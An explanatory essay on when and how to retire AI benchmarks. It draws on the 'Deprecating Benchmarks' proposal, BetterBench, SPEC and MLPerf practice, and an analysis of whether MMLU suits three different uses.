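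## Rules proposed for retiring a benchmark

A saturated benchmark can still serve as a sanity check or help track a long-run trend, so scores alone are not enough to decide when to retire it. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules for making that decision. It uses "deprecation" to mean that evaluators should avoid using all or part of a benchmark on current and future models.

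### Seven reasons to retire a test

The proposal lists seven criteria:

| Criterion | Problem | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Scores are so near the ceiling that further gains carry little information | MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval |
| Contamination | Models have memorised leaked test items | Test questions that turn up in training data |
| Statistical bias | Unbalanced answers reward a shortcut | A test for anomalies with mostly normal cases, where always answering "normal" scores well |
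| Annotation errors | The labels or answer key contain too many mistakes | MMLU's virology section, with errors in 57% of the questions one team analysed |
| Task obsolescence | The task no longer matters, or models have effectively solved it | Making words from jumbled letters, which counts as much as causal reasoning in the BIG-bench collection |
| Invalidated assumptions | The designers' simplifications no longer fit how people use models | "Needle in a haystack", which asks for one fact hidden in a long text, although real searches often need several |
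| Semantic drift | Words, labels or social conventions have changed | A dataset frozen at the moment its designers made it |

San Joaquin and colleagues distinguish full retirement from partial retirement, which they also call upgrading. Partial retirement may be enough to address bias, by rebalancing the answers, or contamination, by removing the leaked items. An obsolete task or an invalid assumption typically calls for full retirement. For annotation errors, the choice depends on how many there are and how much they matter. The paper doesn't assign either kind of retirement to saturation or semantic drift.

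The proposal also sets no thresholds. Its criteria are meant to work like case law, with precedents accumulating over time. This makes them adaptable, but two evaluators can apply the same criterion to the same test and disagree. The team that checked MMLU found errors in 6.49% of its questions overall, and the proposal gives no way to decide whether that is too many. A numerical threshold would have problems too, since the saturation index puts most benchmarks in a different class when its formula counts their questions differently.

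### From assessment to public notice

The process begins with a regular assessment. Assessors track how close scores are to the ceiling, read published criticism and ask users what has gone wrong. If they decide to retire the benchmark, they write a report with the evidence, the affected version, a timetable, an alternative if there is one, and advice on interpreting old results. The last step is a notice, which should preferably appear where the benchmark was first published, with a visible mark like the one journals put on retracted articles. Important users should also be told directly.

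San Joaquin and colleagues include two sample reports, on SWE-bench and SWE-bench Lite. The reports describe real faults in the benchmarks, but the decisions and dates are fictional. In the first, an unnamed governance institution announces in May 2025 that it will partially retire SWE-bench from November, and recommends SWE-bench Verified instead. OpenAI, the best-known supporter of Verified, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, about three months after the switch would have taken effect.

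The label "partial" also mostly doesn't fit the first report, which advises users to move to Verified and declares all the old results invalid for comparison, though it allows cautious use of the remaining tasks. The report on Lite is a better model because it identifies specific faults, such as the 4.3% of problems whose descriptions contain the exact solution, and points to a filtered version without them.

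The proposal is most detailed about the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose AI. The Office would keep a list of retired tests of dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological or chemical weapons. It would notify national authorities, and companies with models on the EU market would have to update their technical reports by a deadline.

San Joaquin and colleagues suggest that blocking access to models tested on retired benchmarks could speed up retirement. This seems too harsh. A developer who runs an old test to catch regressions and publishes the result has done nothing wrong. The proposal's exceptions cover research, archiving and legal investigations but don't mention this use.

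### Maintenance in practice

Someone has to carry out retirement rules, but many benchmarks get little attention after release. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) divided a benchmark's life into design, implementation, documentation, maintenance and retirement. It scored 24 benchmarks against 46 good practices, giving each practice 0 to 15 points.

Maintenance averaged 9.6, just below the 10 that the study treats as reasonably good. It covers basic tasks, namely checking that the code still runs, giving users a way to report faults, and naming someone to contact. The 16 benchmarks for foundation models (large general-purpose models such as GPT-4) averaged 9.1, and the other eight averaged 10.6. MMLU had the lowest weighted average in the study, at 5.5, compared with 11.0 for GPQA. These scores measure upkeep, so they don't show whether a benchmark's questions are sound or whether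 it is saturated.

Reuel and colleagues set no scored criteria for the retirement stage because they could not assess it for benchmarks that were still active. They ask only that developers who stop maintaining a benchmark say so in its official materials. This would help someone who looks up an abandoned benchmark, but it doesn't cover one that is still maintained long after it has stopped being useful.

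### How SPEC and MLPerf replace hardware tests

Computer makers have had formal rules for retiring benchmarks for years. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a non-profit founded in 1988, produces CPU suites that compare computers by timing programs such as compilers and chess engines. According to its *Retired Products*, SPEC retires a product because it has released a replacement or because the underlying technology has become obsolete.

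Those reasons are no more precise than San Joaquin and colleagues' criteria, but the procedure is much more exact. Under SPEC (2024), retiring a benchmark requires a written plan, approval from a steering committee and a public notice. SPEC then accepts results for another three to 12 months, with six recommended, to avoid disrupting its licensees' planning. If a new suite replaces an old one, there can also be a transition period in which anyone who submits a result on the old suite must also submit one on the new suite.

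In May 2026, SPEC (2026) announced the successor to its 2017 CPU suite. Starting three months later, results on the old suite had to come with results on the new one, and SPEC scheduled the old suite's retirement for November. Anyone can still use a retired CPU suite and publish the results, but they must state plainly that SPEC has retired it.

Both rules would suit AI benchmarks. Disclosure allows regression testing to continue without misleading readers. Paired results show how the same systems perform on the old and new tests, providing the overlap needed for a long-run capability index. When ServeTheHome, a hardware review site, tested Intel, AMD and NVIDIA chips on the new suite, they scored about half as high as on the old one, but their relative positions hardly changed. The runs were unofficial, and SPEC warns that the correlation between the suites is far from perfect and offers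 no formula for converting scores.

SPEC's timetable would be harder to copy. The 2017 suite went almost nine years without a successor. OpenAI retracted its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro less than five months after making it, a shorter time than SPEC's usual notice period.

MLPerf measures how fast computer systems train and run AI models. Its organiser, the industry consortium MLCommons, lets each working group choose the tests for a round, by consensus if possible and otherwise by vote. Members can propose removing a test, but the selection procedure doesn't list grounds for removal.

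In practice, MLCommons has treated a change in the models people use as enough reason to replace a benchmark. Version 5.1 of its MLPerf Training suite replaced BERT, which had been in the suite since 2020, with what MLCommons calls a modern model, Llama 3.1 8B. *About MLPerf Training* (2025) explains that the suite's older image generator, Stable Diffusion v2, no longer reflected the architecture of leading models. A task force also examined a proposal to replace GPT-3 with Llama 3.1 405B while the GPT-3 test was still recording progress. MLCommons considered that test a "huge success", and large systems had become more than three times faster on it.

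This precedent applies only partly to tests of language models. MLPerf uses a model as the workload for testing hardware, so an outdated model makes the test less realistic. MMLU tests the model itself, and a new kind of model doesn't automatically make the questions unsuitable.

By late 2026, at least one standards body, SPEC, had adopted a retirement procedure, though for hardware benchmarks. San Joaquin and colleagues' scheme for the EU was only a proposal, and its legal basis was indirect. They rely partly on Article 51(3) of the AI Act, which provides for supplementing the benchmarks used to classify general-purpose models, and they treat a list of retired tests as a way of doing that. NAAIMES's advice to check for saturation is about choosing a benchmark, not retiring one. The empty status fields in the Evaluation Cards database suggest that formal retirement of AI benchmarks was still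 rare in 2026.

### MMLU for three uses

San Joaquin and colleagues recommend that lists of retired tests take account of the context in which people use them. MMLU shows why. The table applies the seven criteria to three uses, and since the criteria have no thresholds, the entries are judgements:

| Criterion | Checking a completion model in training | Comparing chat models | Choosing an agent |
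|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Minor, because a half-trained model has room to improve | Serious for leading models, less so for small ones | Serious if the agents use leading models |
| Contamination | Manageable, because developers can search their own training data | Serious, because exposure differs between models | Serious, because agents may also look up answers |
| Statistical bias | Minor if the model can't exploit clues in the options | Moderate, because some models exploit them better | Moderate, for the same reason |
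| Annotation errors | Minor, because every version faces the same key | Serious when models are a few points apart | Serious when agents are a few points apart |
| Task obsolescence | Minor, because a fall in knowledge is worth catching | Moderate, because users want more than exam answers | Serious, because the agent's job is to complete tasks |
| Invalidated assumptions | Minor, because log-likelihood scoring suits the model | Moderate, but written answers can help | Serious, because the test assumes answers from memory |
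| Semantic drift | Minor | Minor, though some facts may be out of date | Minor, though an agent may find a newer fact than the key has |
| **Verdict** | Keep | Retire for leading models, keep for weaker ones | Retire |

Whether to retire MMLU depends on what it is used for. A developer checking successive versions of one completion model can tolerate a flawed answer key, because its mistakes affect every version in much the same way. The mistakes matter a great deal for leading chat models. In Zhu and colleagues' sample, models with an MMLU score missed roughly 12% of the points, and errors in 6.49% of the questions could account for more than half of that. Correcting the key would do little for someone choosing an agent, who needs to know whether the agent can finish a job with tools.

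A single "retired" label would therefore be wrong for at least one of these uses. San Joaquin and colleagues' sample reports have entries for the benchmark's version, the affected tasks and the timetable, but not for the test's purpose or the kind of model. An MMLU report in this format could list some questions as retired, but it would have no obvious place to note that the whole set still works for completion models. Adding those two entries would be a simple improvement.

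### How to detect a change of interface

None of the seven criteria covers interfaces. Contamination, bias, annotation errors and semantic drift all concern the data, which stay the same when a chat model becomes an agent. Saturation is judged from scores, and a faulty harness can make a benchmark look less saturated than it is. Both of the usual scoring methods put GPT-OSS near chance on Berriche and colleagues' cybersecurity questions, but it scored 84.7% with a repaired harness.

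The remaining criteria are task obsolescence and invalidated assumptions. If a benchmark assumes that models answer from memory, for example, that assumption fails once people run the models with a search engine. Neither criterion comes with a way to check whether it has been met, so somebody has to notice the problem and argue for retiring the benchmark.

A proper test would run the old questions on the same models under both interfaces and compare the rankings. One measure for this is Kendall's $\tau$. Take every pair of models, and let $C$ be the number of pairs that the two interfaces put in the same order and $D$ the number they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties,

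$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Identical rankings give 1, fully reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

Laban and colleagues have already collected suitable data by giving models the same tasks as single prompts and as conversations. The seven models with the best single-prompt averages form 21 pairs. On tool calls, 10 pairs rank in the same order in both formats and 11 rank in the opposite order, so $\tau$ is −0.05 and the single-prompt ranking is almost useless for predicting the ranking in conversation. On the school word problems, 14 pairs keep the same order and seven reverse, so $\tau$ is 0.33.

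These figures alone don't justify retiring the benchmark, because the seven models' single-prompt scores on tool calls were close together and chance may have determined part of their order. An evaluator should first run the old format twice and compare the two rankings. If the two runs give a $\tau$ of 0.9 and the change of interface gives −0.05, the interface is probably responsible. If the two runs also disagree, the test is too noisy or too saturated to rank these models in either format. Seven models are also very few for estimating $\tau$.

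The evaluator also needs to check the harness under both interfaces, or they may mistake a broken parser for a change in what the test measures. $\tau$ can't show which ranking is better, so the evaluator also needs an outside measure, such as how well people do when they use each model, as in the Oxford medical trial.

If the rankings disagree, full retirement may still be unnecessary. San Joaquin and colleagues typically recommend it when a benchmark's assumptions have been invalidated, but assumptions about the interface are often in the harness rather than the questions. Fixing the colon rule that gave 01.AI's models zero on GSM8K, for example, would not have required discarding any problems. A better default would be to retire the old harness first, and the questions only if no reasonable harness makes them useful.

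Evaluators have to run this kind of test while both interfaces still exist. Providers have been withdrawing text completion and token probabilities, so evaluators may have to rely on open models for the older format. They also need working code, but Reuel and colleagues found that 17 of the 24 benchmarks they assessed had no easy-to-run script for replicating the original results. A copy of MLCommons' *Contributing* guidelines requires the data and saved models for an MLPerf test to remain available until the test is retired, plus a year after its last use.

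### Who should decide

San Joaquin and colleagues would usually start with the benchmark's creators, who know it best. They would also let government agencies, industry bodies and public-interest groups retire a test, because its creators may have moved on or be reluctant to admit their work is out of date. Users and outside researchers are often better placed to notice that an assumption no longer holds.

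The paper's appendix describes a hypothetical university group that has built a test of whether models can help synthesise controlled chemicals. In one scenario, the group has run out of money and doesn't answer a safety institute's request to retire the test, so the institute waits for a fixed period and then lists the test as retired. In another, the institute considers the matter urgent and acts before telling the group. The group appeals and adds new data and chemicals to the test, and the institute directs users to the improved version.

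An appeal needs at least a named contact, a timetable and the option of partial retirement. The proposal adds a review board of independent experts. This is important when a government body made the original decision, because otherwise the same officials could judge their own work. However, a review board could be slow. A test of dangerous abilities may need a warning label during the appeal so that nobody relies on it.

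The companies whose models take the tests have the clearest conflict of interest. San Joaquin and colleagues worry mainly that developers will keep flawed tests that make their models look good. But a developer can also find fault with a test just as a competitor takes the lead. On tests meant to rule out dangerous abilities, a high score is unwelcome, so a developer whose model scores high has a reason to call the test uninformative. That reason exists even when there is good evidence that the test is uninformative, as with Anthropic's hacking tests.

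SPEC handles conflicts of interest by putting competitors on the same committees. Its CPU committee includes AMD, Arm, Intel and NVIDIA. The steering committee, which approves retirements and hears appeals, passes a motion only if more than two-thirds of the members voting yes or no support it. If nine members vote, seven have to agree, so no company can retire a test by itself. The drawback is that three members can keep an outdated test in use.

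MLCommons also depends on competitors. AMD, which submits results to MLPerf, led development of the test that replaced BERT. As a check, MLCommons generally has an advisory board review proposals for new tests, and its working groups try to get opinions from people who don't submit results. The procedure doesn't describe a similar outside review for removing a test.

A committee of AI developers could work the same way, but it would probably need members who don't sell models, since the developers might all be happy to retire a test that makes every model look unsafe. SPEC's paired results offer a further protection. A developer that had to publish its final score on the old test beside its first score on the new one couldn't use the change to hide a bad result, though it could still argue that the old test was flawed.

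The first scores on a replacement need the same protection. When SPEC launches a suite, its rules allow a "blind submission", in which companies send in results, see their competitors' results and may then withdraw their own. This encourages companies to take part, but it also lets them remove the weakest results before publication. An AI developer with the same option could leave an old test because of a poor score and then withhold a poor score on the new one.
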